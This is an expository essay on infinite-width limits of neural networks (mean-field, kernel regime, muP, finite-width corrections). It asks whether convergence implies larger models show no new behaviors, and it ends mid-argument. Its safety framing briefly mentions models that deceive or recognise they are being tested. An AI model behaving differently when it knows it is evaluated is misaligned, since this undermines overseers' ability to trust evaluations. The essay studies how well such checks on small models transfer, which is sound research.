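# Does convergence to an infinite-width limit rule out new behaviors in larger models?

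## Wide networks and the limit they approach

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights until the function fits a set of examples. The network's basic units, called neurons, are arranged in layers, and the number of neurons in a layer is the network's width, written N. Under some training setups, networks approach a single limiting network, called the infinite-width limit, as N grows. This limit describes the whole course of training, including its end point.

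If a wide network approximates the limit well and a wider one approximates it better, a larger AI model would seem able only to do more exactly what a smaller one already does. Behavior that first appears in large models, such as a model's knowledge that it is being tested, would then need an explanation other than size. The opposing view is that small models are far from the limit and lack capacities that the limit has. Deciding between these views requires knowing exactly what converges to what, and under which conditions.

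### Loss, training steps and parameterization

Training starts from random weights, called the initialization. Each training example pairs an input x with a desired output y, and the loss measures how far the network's output f(x) is from y, for instance as a squared difference. Each training step calculates how the loss would change with each weight, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The learning rate controls the size of the move. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) repeats this step, using one example or a small batch each time.

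Widening a network involves more than choosing N. Because more neurons feed into every sum, the initial weights may need to shrink, the output may need a small multiplier, or the learning rate may need to change. A parameterization is a rule that settles these choices for every width. In *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks*, Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2024) trained image-recognition networks of width 64 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled pictures, and then widened them by two different rules that coincide exactly at width 64. As the networks widened, the loss on unseen pictures got worse under one rule and improved under the other. The two rules lead to different limits, and a network with a single hidden layer is enough to show why.

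### A network as an average over neurons

Take the two-layer network

f(x) = (1/N) Σ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x), with i running from 1 to N.

Neuron i has incoming weights wᵢ and an outgoing weight aᵢ, and φ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The factor 1/N makes the output an average over neurons, so it depends only on the distribution ρ of the pairs (a, w). With infinitely many neurons, the sum becomes an integral, and f(x) is the expected value of a·φ(w·x) for a neuron drawn at random from ρ.

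Training moves that distribution. Write χ for the derivative of the loss with respect to the output on the current example, so that χ gives the direction and strength of the correction the output needs. With a learning rate of ηN (the N makes up for the 1/N in front of the sum), one step changes neuron i as follows:

aᵢ ← aᵢ − η χ φ(wᵢ·x)

wᵢ ← wᵢ − η χ aᵢ φ′(wᵢ·x) x

These formulas depend on the other neurons only through χ, and χ depends on them only through their average. In a wide network, one neuron hardly affects that average, so each neuron moves as if χ were independent of it, even though all the neurons together determine χ. Physicists call this a mean-field description.

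Dmitry, in *Mean field sequence*, compares the neuron to a neighborhood bakery, which depends on the economy but can't bring it down. To test this picture, he trained a wide two-layer network on a task with two-dimensional inputs and froze it as a background. He then trained 2,048 single neurons against that background, each independently and from its own random start. Together they formed the same clover-leaf pattern as the original network and reached a very similar loss. When he used a wrong background, the neurons did not reproduce the pattern.

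The proofs for two-layer networks came earlier. *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layers Neural Networks* (Mei, Montanari and Nguyen, 2018) showed that when the number of neurons, N, is much larger than the input dimension, SGD closely follows a differential equation for the distribution of neurons. N does not appear in that equation, and *Mean-field theory of two-layers neural networks* (2019) presents this as a strength of the equation, since it accounts for the observation that the exact number of neurons makes little difference. *Mean Field Limit of the Learning Dynamics of Multilayer Neural Networks* (2019) states the result most plainly. If the initial distribution of neurons converges as N grows, and the step size shrinks toward zero, then at each later time the distribution converges to a deterministic distribution that changes during training.

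### The lazy limit

The sum can instead be scaled by 1/√N. At initialization the outgoing weights are random with mean zero, so the N terms mostly cancel and their sum has a size of about √N. Dividing by √N therefore gives an output of size about 1, while dividing by N gives an output close to zero.

The cancellation stops once training begins, because each step pushes all neurons in directions that add up. Suppose every neuron's contribution changes by a small amount δ in the useful direction. Under the 1/√N scaling, the output then changes by N·δ/√N = √N·δ. To shift the output by 1, each contribution needs to change by only 1/√N, which is 0.01 at width 10,000. As N grows, the change in any single neuron shrinks toward zero, yet the network still fits the data. Under the 1/N scaling, the output changes by only δ, so each neuron has to change by an amount that does not shrink with width.

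When weights barely move, the network behaves like a linear function of its weights. Training in the limit then follows the formula

fₜ₊₁(x) = fₜ(x) − η K(x, xₜ) χₜ,

where xₜ is the example at step t and K, the neural tangent kernel, is a measure of similarity between two inputs. The architecture and the initialization determine K once and for all, and training never alters it. Researchers call this the lazy or kernel regime. What it lacks is feature learning, the change of a network's internal representations during training.

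The absence of feature learning in the kernel limit is a serious limitation. In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020), Yang and Hu proved that pretraining in this limit doesn't help with a later task, because a new output layer on top of the pretrained representations does no better than one on top of random representations. They also calculated the kernel and feature-learning limits for Word2Vec, an early method that assigns each word a vector so that similar words lie close together. In the kernel limit, the vectors for American cities and states were mixed essentially at random. Under a feature-learning parameterization, the two groups separated, and the separation grew clearer with width.

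The difference between lazy and feature-learning networks also appears at small widths. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an experiment in which a "student" network of 200 neurons learns to imitate a "teacher" of three. The student's output is (α/200) Σ aᵢ ReLU(wᵢ·x), and only α varies. With α = 0.1, the student's weights grow and gather around the teacher's three directions. With α = 30, they hardly move, though the loss still falls. (The 1/√N scaling would correspond to α of about 14.) Because the behavior of such a small network changes drastically with α, "lazy" and "feature-learning" do describe a matter of degree in finite networks. Dmitry objects that it makes no sense to ask which regime a real network is in, since the distinction strictly applies only at infinite width. That seems right as a point about definitions.

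### The maximal update parameterization

Deeper networks contain N×N weight matrices between their hidden layers, so changing the output multiplier is not enough. Yang and Hu studied the family of parameterizations in which multipliers, initial weights and learning rate all scale as powers of N. They excluded unstable parameterizations, where some quantity grows without bound as N grows, and trivial ones, where the output never changes. They proved, assuming that φ is tanh or a smoothed ReLU, that every remaining parameterization either learns features in the limit or follows a fixed kernel, but not both. The default in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, belongs to the kernel group because it is stable only if the learning rate shrinks as 1/N, and at that rate the features do not change in the limit.

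*Tensor Programs V* (2022), by Yang, Hu and colleagues, uses a small example to show where the instability comes from. The network has one hidden layer, no nonlinearity, and a single number as input and output, so f(x) = (V·U)x for two vectors of length N. In the standard parameterization, the entries of U start with a size of about 1 and those of V about 1/√N, so V·U is about 1 in size. One training step with learning rate 1 turns V into V + θU and U into U + θV, where θ is a moderate number that depends on the loss. The new output contains the term θ(U·U)x. Because U·U is a sum of N squares, which cannot cancel, this term has a size of about Nθx. The output therefore jumps to roughly 1,000θx at width 1,000 and 10,000θx at width 10,000.

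Microsoft Research's *On infinitely wide neural networks that exhibit feature learning* explains that initial weights are independent of the activations they multiply, so their products largely cancel when summed. Weight updates depend on the data that produced the activations, so their products add up instead, making the sum larger by a factor of √N. A parameterization that allows feature learning has to account for both cases.

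The maximal update parameterization, or μP, does so. In the small example, it makes the entries of V of size 1/N and uses learning rates of 1/N for V and N for U. The troublesome term becomes θ(U·U)/N, which is about θ. The matching term from the update of U, θN(V·V), is also about θ, so after one step the output is close to 2θx at any large width.

For a network of any depth under SGD, Yang and Hu write each layer's weights as a multiplier times the numbers that training adjusts. The μP rules are then:

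| Layer | Multiplier | Variance of initial weights | Learning rate | What the rule prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | √N | 1/N | η | A frozen first layer, whose representations would otherwise move by only about 1/N |
| Hidden | 1 | 1/N | η | Signals that explode or die out from layer to layer at initialization |
| Output | 1/√N | 1/N | η | An output that blows up after the first step |

The learning rate η does not depend on width in either μP or the lazy 1/√N scaling. μP stays out of the lazy regime because of how this rate combines with the multipliers and initial weights in the table. A multiplier m scales the effect of each update by m², so the same rules can be written without multipliers by adjusting the learning rates and initial weights. *Tensor Programs V* does this with learning rates of ηN for the input layer, η for the hidden layers and η/N for the output layer, whose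 initial weights then have variance 1/N². Under Adam, a common alternative to SGD, the learning rate of the hidden layers has to fall as 1/N. For a single hidden layer, μP amounts to the averaging network with its factor of 1/N. Yang and Hu proved that μP is the only stable parameterization in their family under which every weight matrix moves as far as stability allows and the initial output weights also keep an effect.

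### What Yang and Hu proved

The convergence theorem applies to a fixed architecture (the number of layers, the function φ, and the dimension of the input), loss function, learning rate, ordered sequence of training examples, and number of steps t. Once these are fixed and any input x is chosen, the network's output fₜ(x) after t steps converges almost surely to a definite number as the width of the hidden layers goes to infinity under μP. "Almost surely" means with probability one over the random initial weights, so in the limit the output doesn't depend on which random numbers the training started from.

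Yang and Hu's proof requires only mild smoothness conditions on φ and the loss. Unlike the earlier mean-field proofs, it does not require the step size to shrink. They state the theorem for one and two hidden layers and extend it to any depth in their appendices. They say the same technique covers practically any architecture, including transformers, the design behind today's language models.

With one hidden layer and a single number as input, anyone can calculate the limit. Take one random neuron whose a and w start as independent draws from a standard bell curve, apply the two update rules to it, and replace the average over N neurons by an expected value. (In deeper networks the same N×N matrix carries signals forward and corrections backward, and this creates a correlation that the calculation has to track.) If φ does nothing, so that φ(z) = z, the current a and w are always combinations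 of their starting values:

a = A a₀ + B w₀ and w = C a₀ + D w₀.

The output is (AC + BD)x, so four numbers describe an infinitely wide network. They start at A = D = 1 and B = C = 0. Suppose the only training example is x = 1 with target y = 1, the loss is ½(f − y)², and η = 0.25. The first step changes B and C to 0.25, which raises the output on x = 1 from 0 to 0.5. The output is 0.77 after the second step and 0.91 after the third.

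With a target of −1, the same architecture gives −0.5, −0.77 and −0.91. The limit therefore depends on the data and the length of training as well as the architecture. Training for three steps leads to a different limiting function than training for three hundred. A small model trained briefly and a large model trained longer on more text approximate different limits.

The theorem applies to each input and each number of training steps separately, and it does not give a width at which the approximation becomes good. Yang and Hu remark that a quantitative version is possible, and that in some earlier proofs a wider network stays close to the limit for longer. The theorem also assumes that only the width grows. Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026), in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, likewise fix the input dimension, batch size and number of steps in this setting, and they describe its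 predictions of performance as overly optimistic when the amount of data is large compared with the model. Limits in which training time grows with width need a separate analysis.

### The size of the random error

Networks of the same finite width, trained on the same data from different random initial weights, give different outputs on a given input. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2023), in *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations*, calculated this variation for networks that learn features. The variance across initializations falls as 1/N, where N is the width, so the standard deviation falls as 1/√N. Increasing the width from 256 to 4,096, a factor of 16, reduces the variance by a factor of 16 and the standard deviation by a factor of 4.

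In the linear example, the output on x = 1 before training is the average of N independent products aᵢwᵢ, each with variance 1. Its standard deviation is therefore 1/√N, or 0.0625 at width 256 and 0.0156 at width 4,096.

The law gives the ratio of the scatter at two widths but not its size at either, which depends on the network and the task. Bordelon and Pehlevan found that variance in the internal representations of deep networks can build up considerably from layer to layer. In a two-layer model with more weights than training examples, they found that the effects of finite width grew with the size of the training set and shrank with stronger feature learning. They also report that corrections beyond the leading 1/N term seem to matter for large samples or realistic tasks.

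Averaging the outputs of many networks removes the scatter but not the finite-width bias, the part of a narrow network's shortfall against the limit that remains after averaging. According to Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, the average output at width N differs from the limit by order 1/N. The scatter is of order 1/√N, but the two can contribute about equally to a squared loss. The scatter contributes its variance, which is of order 1/N. A bias b changes the loss by roughly 2b times the limit's own remaining error, so its effect is also of order 1/N. In the experiments of Atanasov and colleagues, bias tended to be the larger part of the gap. Late in training, smaller corrections can also accumulate at a fixed width, so the leading 1/N terms alone may no longer describe the gap well.

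### Scale-consistent training dynamics

The theorem concerns the limit as N goes to infinity, while an engineer has finite networks, say one of width 512 and another of width 8,192. The training dynamics of these two networks are scale-consistent if their loss, predictions and internal representations are nearly the same at each training step. Matching loss is the weakest of these conditions, since two networks can have the same average loss but make mistakes on different inputs.

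Representations are harder to compare because the wider network has neurons without a counterpart in the narrower one. Researchers therefore look at quantities that mean the same thing at every width, such as the histogram of activations in a layer and the feature kernel. The feature kernel measures how similarly a layer represents two inputs. It is the product of a neuron's activations on the two inputs, averaged over all neurons in the layer.

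Networks can converge to an infinite-width limit and still train differently at each width. Under the 1/√N scaling, for example, narrow networks learn features, but networks gradually stop doing so as they widen. In deep linear networks, Lauditi and colleagues tracked the directions in which training stretches the weight matrices most. Growth along these directions depended strongly on width under the 1/√N scaling but was much more uniform across widths under μP.

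If networks of different widths train alike, they should also share their best learning rate. *Tensor Programs V* reports a test of this on CIFAR-10. In the standard parameterization, the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten between widths 256 and 8,192, whereas under μP the best rate at width 128 was still the best at 8,192. The paper also describes tuning the training settings on a language model with 40 million weights and copying them to a model with 6.7 billion, which outperformed the published results of the GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning used 7% as much compute as the larger model's training run.

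Learning-rate transfer is useful to engineers but is only indirect evidence of scale consistency. Two networks can have the same optimal learning rate but follow different training trajectories, and Lauditi and colleagues point out that the best rate under μP can stay the same even when the loss varies considerably with width.

Many theorists nevertheless believe that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones, much as a computer approximates a continuous flow by values on a grid. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has yet made it precise or proved it. They write that it would be false if finite size had some general benefit that nothing else could provide.

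## The argument that larger models can show nothing new

The Discretization Hypothesis is about performance. Getting from there to a claim about behavior takes a longer argument:

1. A feature-learning limit exists for networks that differ only in width.
2. Developers train the models in use in such a way that wider versions approach this limit.
3. Small models are already close to it.
4. Models that are close in loss and predictions are also close in behavior.

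It would follow that a larger model brings no new behavior and only does more exactly what a smaller one already does.

This argument is a reconstruction. Theorists have published versions of the first three premises, but they don't draw the conclusion, and no alignment writer appears to have defended the whole argument in print.

Yang and Hu's theorem establishes premise 1 under the conditions it states. Premises 2 and 3 require measurements of how far real networks are from the limit, which the next section covers. The section after that covers tasks that narrow networks fail to learn, as a second test of premise 3. Premise 4 depends on what counts as an emergent behavior, which a later section discusses. Situational awareness then serves as a test case for premise 4.

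### The case for the argument

Defenders of the argument can accept that larger models make fewer mistakes. They claim that a wider network improves only gradually, because it approximates the same limit more closely. They would also insist on comparing networks that differ only in width, all trained with μP on the same data in the same order. If a model with ten times as many weights shows a new ability, but its developers also trained it on ten times as much text, defenders can attribute the ability to the extra text.

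Premise 1 has to specify a feature-learning limit because the kernel limit describes practical networks badly. In a post, Microsoft Research notes that kernel limits, even when calculated exactly, do worse than finite networks on image classification, on Word2Vec and on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. It takes this as a sign that practical networks converge to something else. An argument from the kernel limit would also imply that networks lose abilities as they widen, because they would stop learning features.

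The best evidence for premise 4 concerns individual predictions. Atanasov and colleagues picked one test example at random from an image task and one from a language task, then tracked the score that networks of different widths gave to the correct answer during training. The scores began to agree at large widths. In an image-recognition network, the internal representations also matched across widths.

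Safety research would become much easier if the conclusion held. A team could train a small model, search it for deception or for signs that it recognizes tests, and apply the result to every wider model with the same training. Researchers who trace the internal mechanisms of networks could study a small one, which takes less compute. Dangerous abilities would show up first in models too weak to do much damage with them. Engineers already carry learning rates over from small networks to large ones, so there is some precedent for hoping that behavior carries over too. But relying on the conclusion would be dangerous if it were wrong, because a reassuring result from a small model would then be little evidence about the large model that people actually use.

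### What theorists have written

Simon and colleagues come closest to this conclusion in their Discretization Hypothesis. They write that under this hypothesis, a larger model performs better essentially because it has less discretization error, though it requires more computation. They present this as a question for future research, asking whether it is the right way to understand width and depth at all. *thoughts on learning mechanics*, a LessWrong post about their paper, also lists the question among the field's open problems. Its author works on this kind of theory and is enthusiastic about the program.

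Even if the hypothesis is true, it does not settle premise 4. Simon and colleagues compare three ways of studying neural networks to physics, biology and psychology. Their own theory corresponds to physics and mostly describes coarse averages over many weights and examples. A model's capabilities, personality and goals belong to psychology, the level they consider farthest from their own. Nearly all the behaviors that worry safety researchers are at the psychology level.

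Atanasov and colleagues support a version of premises 1 to 3. They write that networks trained under μP approach their infinite-width behavior at the scales used in practice, and they call the feature-learning limit representative of realistic wide networks. But in their experiments, a single wider network still did better than an average of several narrower ones, so approaching the limit at practical scales doesn't mean that width no longer matters there.

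Premise 2 runs into a difficulty unrelated to measurement, because developers seldom increase a model's width alone. A larger model usually gets more data and more layers too, so there is no single limit to consider. Simon and colleagues explain that when two quantities grow together, the result can depend on their ratio, so a limit with ten training examples per neuron may differ from one with a hundred. They think such joint limits are probably necessary for understanding compute-optimal training, in which developers increase model size and the amount of data together to minimize loss for a given compute budget. If only the network grows, it eventually has enough weights to fit every example in a fixed data set exactly, and that limit does not reproduce the regular improvement with size that real models show.

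Increasing the depth causes a similar problem. In a residual network, each layer adds its contribution to a running total, so the contributions have to shrink as the number of layers grows. Theorists can divide each contribution by the number of layers or by the square root of that number, and both choices give a stable limit. Simon and colleagues report that in transformers the two limits are qualitatively different solutions, and that it isn't yet clear which is more important to study. Transformers can also grow in the number and size of their attention heads, the components that pass information between positions in a text, and some designs in the number of specialized subnetworks.

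A defender of the argument could reply that these points concern only data and depth, and that increasing width alone adds no new behaviors. The logic of that narrower claim is worth checking.

### The width beyond which little changes

Write f_N(x) for the output of a network of width N on input x, and f_∞(x) for the output of the limit. Convergence means that for any tolerance ε, however small, there is a width N₀ beyond which

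|f_N(x) − f_∞(x)| < ε.

Convergence to an infinite-width limit means that there is some width, N₀, beyond which widening the network changes very little. For networks with random initial weights, this holds with high probability. But convergence sets no upper bound on N₀; the theorem would be equally true if N₀ were 500 or 50 billion.

*thoughts on learning mechanics* gives a relevant example, although it uses it for another purpose. If a falling object's size and shape stay fixed while its density increases, air resistance matters less, and in the limit the object falls under gravity alone. A rock comes close to this limit, while a beach ball drifts down slowly. Someone who knows only that the limit exists cannot tell whether a particular ball will fall like the rock. The post also warns that choosing the relevant limit can be tricky.

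N₀, the width beyond which a network stays within a tolerance ε of its limit, depends on both ε and the task. Suppose the gap between a network of width N and the limit is c/√N, where c is a constant that depends on the task. Then N₀ is (c/ε)². With c = 100, a tolerance of 0.5 requires a width of 40,000, 0.1 requires a million, and 0.01 requires a hundred million. With c = 1, the same tolerances require widths of 4, 100 and 10,000. So a network can be practically at the limit on one task and far from it on another.

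The required width also depends on training time. If the gap grew in proportion to the number of steps, a run ten times as long would raise c tenfold and N₀ by a factor of 100. Real gaps need not follow that rule, but the example shows why a width that is ample early in training may be too small later.

Because N₀ depends on the task, networks can keep gaining new abilities as they get wider, even if performance on every task converges. Imagine an endless list of tasks, numbered k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, where a network needs a width of at least 1,000k² to learn task k. Every task has a finite N₀, so performance on each one converges. A network of width 4,000 can do the first two tasks, one of width 16,000 the first four, and one of width 100,000 the first ten. Each sufficiently large increase in width brings a new ability, without end. The defender needs a single width that is enough for all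 the tasks of interest, which a theorem about one input at a time doesn't provide. Experiments are needed to find out whether real tasks have such minimum widths, called critical widths.

### A preference that changes sign

Suppose a model has to choose between two answers, A and B. It calculates a score for each, and its preference is the score of A minus the score of B. The model gives answer A if the preference is positive and answer B if it is negative. Let the preference depend on width as follows:

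preference = 1 − 100/√N.

| Width N | 100/√N | Preference | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 2 | −1 | B |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0 | Tie |
| 40,000 | 0.5 | +0.5 | A |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | +0.9 | A |
| Infinite | 0 | +1 | A |

The preference converges to 1 without jumping. Between widths 9,900 and 10,100 it rises from about −0.005 to about +0.005, a change barely visible on a graph. Yet every network narrower than 10,000 answers B and every wider one answers A.

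The infinitely wide network also gives answer A. The argument is right that large models approximate this limit more and more exactly, but the small model gives the opposite answer. The slogan "larger models only do the same thing more exactly" confuses approximating the limit more exactly with doing what the small model does more exactly. These are the same only if the small model is already close enough to the limit, and at width 2,500 the gap is 2, twice the size of the limit's own preference. Answer A is therefore new compared with the small model's behavior, though not compared with the limit's.

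The formula is made up, and its square root makes the gap shrink more slowly than theory suggests for an average over many networks, where the gap is of order 1/N. But the answer would still flip at width 10,000 if the preference were 1 − 10,000/N. The example does rely on a large constant, and a defender could fairly ask whether real constants are ever that large. Premise 3 raises the same question, which logic can't settle.

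In this example, convergence can still help a safety researcher predict the new behavior. Suppose a team trains networks of width 2,500, 3,600 and 4,900. All three answer B, so a team that records only the answers sees no sign of change. The preferences are −1, −0.67 and −0.43. Plotted against 1/√N, they lie on a straight line that reaches zero at width 10,000 and +1 at infinite width. A team that records the preferences and knows the rate of convergence can predict the flip without training a network that shows it. Smooth convergence can thus make a new behavior predictable without ruling it out. Whether the behavior seems sudden depends partly on the metric.

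### When closeness does guarantee the same behavior

Although the argument is unsound, a narrower version of it holds. If a small and a large model are both within ε of the limit on some input, their preferences differ by less than 2ε. With ε = 0.1, if the small model's preference for A is 0.6, the large model's is between 0.4 and 0.8, so both give the same answer. If the small model's preference for A is 0.15, the large model's is between −0.05 and 0.35, so the large model could give either answer.

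So premise 4 holds for choices with a wide enough margin, provided someone has measured ε on the inputs that matter. If the gap between a network of width N and the limit is c/√N, and the limit's top answer leads by a margin m, the network must agree with the limit once N exceeds (c/m)². Halving the margin quadruples the width required, so the guarantee covers close decisions last. The theorem does not imply that the decisions safety researchers care about have wide margins.

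Matching average loss gives much weaker assurance. Suppose that text about a model's own situation makes up one in 100,000 of the words in a test set, and that a larger model's loss on those words falls from 5 to 1. That lowers the average loss over the whole set by only 0.00004. Two models' loss curves could therefore look the same even if only one of the models had learned to use a category of information. A spot check of individual predictions would probably miss the difference too, unless the sample happened to include the right words.

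*thoughts on learning mechanics* mentions the hypothesis that a model acquires one concrete capability after another during training, each in a small abrupt jump, while the total loss falls smoothly. The post expresses the hope that a theory able to predict how fast loss falls with scale would help to test this. If the hypothesis is right, a smooth loss curve is poor evidence that the model has gained no new abilities.

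### An exchange about gas molecules and trained networks

In a 2026 exchange on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI safety, participants debated the related question of whether general laws of training depend on what a network has learned. The exchange began with the claim that humans cannot secure a matrix of 175 billion numbers. One participant replied that this was like saying humans cannot secure an engine containing 10²³ gas molecules. Systems with many parts often obey laws much simpler than a list of those parts.

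One objection to the gas comparison was that a single weight can matter enormously to a network's behavior, while a single molecule never matters to an engine. The comparison's author doubted that networks are generally so sensitive, since such a network would train badly. Another objection was that nobody knows the laws that apply to superintelligent systems or can run experiments on them. The author answered that results in the style of statistical physics, such as how the training algorithm affects the order in which networks learn features, probably don't depend on the intelligence of whatever the weights implement. This was meant only as a reply to the argument from the sheer number of weights, and the author expressly did not claim that aligning a superintelligence would be easy, or even possible.

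A critic then raised the insensitivity as an objection. Nearly all results about wide networks, the critic said, hold more or less regardless of the training data, so they cannot explain behavior that arises from training on meaningful data but not on random garbage. The author agreed about most of the older work on the kernel limit but said that mean-field theory does depend on the data. The critic granted that the data enter the equations, but said that the theory only maps one distribution to another and adds no understanding of what makes some data intelligent.

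As Dmitry explains, mean-field theory treats neurons somewhat like particles in a gas, each fairly simple, but still allows large-scale structure to form among them. That structure depends on the task, however, and the critic seems right that a law holding regardless of what a network has learned can't be used to find out what it has learned.

Yang and Hu's theorem is a law of this kind. It covers any fixed sequence of training examples, including photographs with randomly shuffled labels. It guarantees a limit for the four-number network whether the target is 1 or −1, though the two limits give opposite outputs. To find out which behaviors a limit has, one must compute it from the actual data. This takes a few lines of arithmetic for a toy network, but for a language model the practical substitute is to train networks of increasing width and compare them.

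## How far real networks are from the limit

The fullest comparison of this kind still appears to be *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, a 2023 study by Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues. They trained networks of several widths under μP on the same examples in the same order. Since nobody can train an infinitely wide network on such data, they used the widest network in each experiment as a proxy for the limit. Width meant the number of channels in each layer for image networks, and the length of the vector that represents each position in the text for transformers.

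| Data | Network | Length of training | Width close to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, about five million generated pictures | ResNet-18, an image-recognition network | One pass | 128 |
| ImageNet, about a million labelled photographs | ResNet-18 | Four passes, with random changes to the pictures | About 512 |
| Wikitext-103, articles from Wikipedia | Transformer with four layers | One pass | About 4,000 |
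| C4, text from the web | GPT-2-style transformer | 2.5 billion tokens (short pieces of text) | None given; the loss curves separate late in training |

The widths in the last column refer to the loss. Vyas and colleagues point out that these widths are all realistic, since GPT-3 has a width of up to 12,288.

They also compared the networks' predictions, first on single test examples and then across many. For the second comparison, they measured how far each network's score for the correct answer was from the widest network's score, and averaged this distance over the examples. It shrank steadily as the networks widened. That alone would be weak evidence of convergence, because the distance has to reach zero at the widest network whether or not a limit exists. So they also compared each width with the next one up, and those differences shrank too.

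The internal representations also matched across widths. On CIFAR-5m, the histogram of the values entering a layer's neurons started out as a bell curve, and training changed its shape considerably, in the same way at every large width. This rules out the explanation that the networks matched because none of them had learned features. The feature kernels, which measure how similarly a layer represents two inputs, grew more alike with width. So did the transformers' attention matrices, which measure how much each position in a text draws on every other position. Early in training on CIFAR-5m, even the small jumps in the loss from one batch to the next coincided across widths.

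These results don't hold for every parameterization. When Vyas and colleagues used the standard parameterization, the widest transformers on Wikitext-103 failed to learn at all at the chosen learning rate. Their evidence that small models are already close to the limit (premise 3) therefore depends on developers training in a way that leads to that limit (premise 2).

### Harder tasks and longer training

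On ImageNet and both text collections, the loss curves of all widths coincided at first. The narrower networks then fell behind, starting with the narrowest. The width needed to match the limit therefore grows during training, and Vyas and colleagues claim consistency across widths only for a fixed training time.

Noci, Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer*, measured how fast this gap opens. They trained image networks under μP for ten passes through CIFAR-10, using a network of width 4,096 to stand in for the infinite-width limit. The gap in loss grew faster than t^0.6, where t is the number of training steps, so a run ten times as long would have a gap at least four times as large. The gap in the largest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel, a measure of how fast the network can change its outputs, grew much faster,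 roughly as t^2.

The next question is how much extra width helps. Vyas and colleagues fitted the loss late in training with the formula

loss = C·N^(−β) + D,

where D is the loss of the infinitely wide network and β sets how quickly the gap closes. The formula fitted very well on ImageNet and Wikitext-103. This supports the existence of a limit, which shrinking differences alone would not establish. (The terms of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … shrink toward zero, yet the sum grows forever.) But β differed between the tasks and was far from 1, the value that the leading 1/N correction predicts. The authors conclude that this theory no longer describes networks well late in training.

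*Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (Ghosh, Wu and Bietti, 2025) reports newer measurements, with an exponent of 0.52 for transformers on WikiText-103 and about 0.77 for two-layer networks on CIFAR-10. To cut its gap to a tenth, a network has to be 10 times as wide if the exponent is 1, about 20 times as wide if it is 0.77, and about 84 times as wide if it is 0.52. If the 0.52 law continued to hold, a transformer would need a width of about 170,000 to have a tenth of the gap found at width 2,048.

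Premise 3 therefore seems right for easy image tasks and doubtful for language. GPT-3's width of 12,288 is well above 4,000, but that figure comes from a four-layer network after one pass through a small collection of articles. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on far more text, and longer training raises the required width. These experiments don't show whether GPT-3 was close to its limit at the end of training, let alone whether a model a tenth as wide would have been.

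Even without training, a real network can also depart from the infinite-width limit because of the number of operations a signal passes through. *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?* (2026), a paper on recurrent networks, reviews work on this effect. In fully connected networks, the infinite-width approximation breaks down when the number of layers grows in proportion to the width. In linear recurrent networks, which apply the same matrix repeatedly, the paper puts the breakdown much earlier, after a number of steps proportional to the square root of the width. Quadrupling the width therefore only doubles the number of steps for which the approximation is reliable.

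### What averaging many narrow networks leaves over

A narrow network does worse than the infinite-width limit because of variance and finite-width bias. Suppose the correct output on some input is 1 and the infinitely wide network gives 0.9. Narrow networks with different random starts give 0.7 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The limit has a squared loss of 0.1² = 0.01, while narrow networks average 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.10, so the total gap is 0.09.

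Averaging the outputs of very many narrow networks cancels their random errors, giving an output of 0.7 and a loss of 0.09. This removes the variance, which contributed 0.01 to the loss. The remaining gap of 0.08 is the finite-width bias. Averaging more networks cannot reduce it, because they all err in the same direction.

Vyas and colleagues ran this test on real networks. They trained several networks of each width from different initial weights, on the same data in the same order, and averaged their scores. On ImageNet, three networks gave most of the benefit of averaging. At small widths, averaging helped somewhat, but the bias was much larger than the variance, and one wide network did better than an ensemble of narrow ones. The bias was larger on harder tasks. At large widths, neither averaging nor further widening made much difference.

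Whether the gap between narrow and wide networks comes from bias or only from variance matters for the claim that larger models only do the same thing more exactly. If the gap were all variance, a small network would be a noisy copy of the large one, and a research team could see what the large one does by averaging a few small ones. Bias means that narrow networks share a behavior the wide network lacks, or all lack one that it has. In the experiments of Vyas and colleagues, the bias came partly from narrow networks learning some components of the task more slowly.

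Variance alone can still be large in very narrow networks. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) describes small models that learn artificial languages, and measures how strongly their representations depend on the individual item and on its class. At width 8, two runs on the same language typically differed by 0.70 in item dependence and 0.73 in class dependence. At width 32, they differed by 0.16 and 0.15. The differences fell by more than the half that the 1/√N law predicts when width quadruples, but a law for wide networks need not apply at width 8.

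The results are more mixed when training repeats the same data many times. When Vyas and colleagues trained networks repeatedly on 200,000 pictures from CIFAR-5m, the gap in training loss remained even at the largest widths they tried, though the gap on unseen pictures nearly vanished. In another experiment, they gave half of 50,000 pictures wrong labels, and some ensembles of narrow networks did better on unseen pictures than ensembles of wider ones.

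Ensembles can also outperform a single larger model in language modelling. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compares training one ever larger model with averaging ever more small models, given unlimited computing power but limited text. The fitted curves level off at a lower loss for the ensemble. Its members also saw the training data in different orders, so averaging removed an additional source of randomness. The finding that ensembles of narrow networks fail to match a wide network is therefore about training on fresh data, where Vyas and colleagues suspect that wider networks always do better.

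### What averages hide

Averaging over predictions can hide a rare difference, just as averaging the loss can. Suppose two networks' scores differ by 1 on one input in a thousand and are identical on the rest. The root-mean-square difference, the kind of average that Vyas and colleagues used for predictions, is then √0.001, or about 0.03, which would look like near-perfect agreement. For the transformers on Wikitext-103, they averaged over 100 test points. A random sample of that size has a 90% chance of containing none of the inputs on which the two hypothetical networks differ.

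Comparing representations has the same weakness. A feature kernel for 1,000 inputs has a million entries, and any single input affects only about 2,000 of them. If a wide network represents one unusual input completely differently, the other 99.8% of the entries can stay the same.

Average agreement can even follow from a theorem without settling anything about rare inputs. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) gives a bound for two separately trained models of size n:

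average squared difference ≤ 4 × (best error at size n − best error at size 2n).

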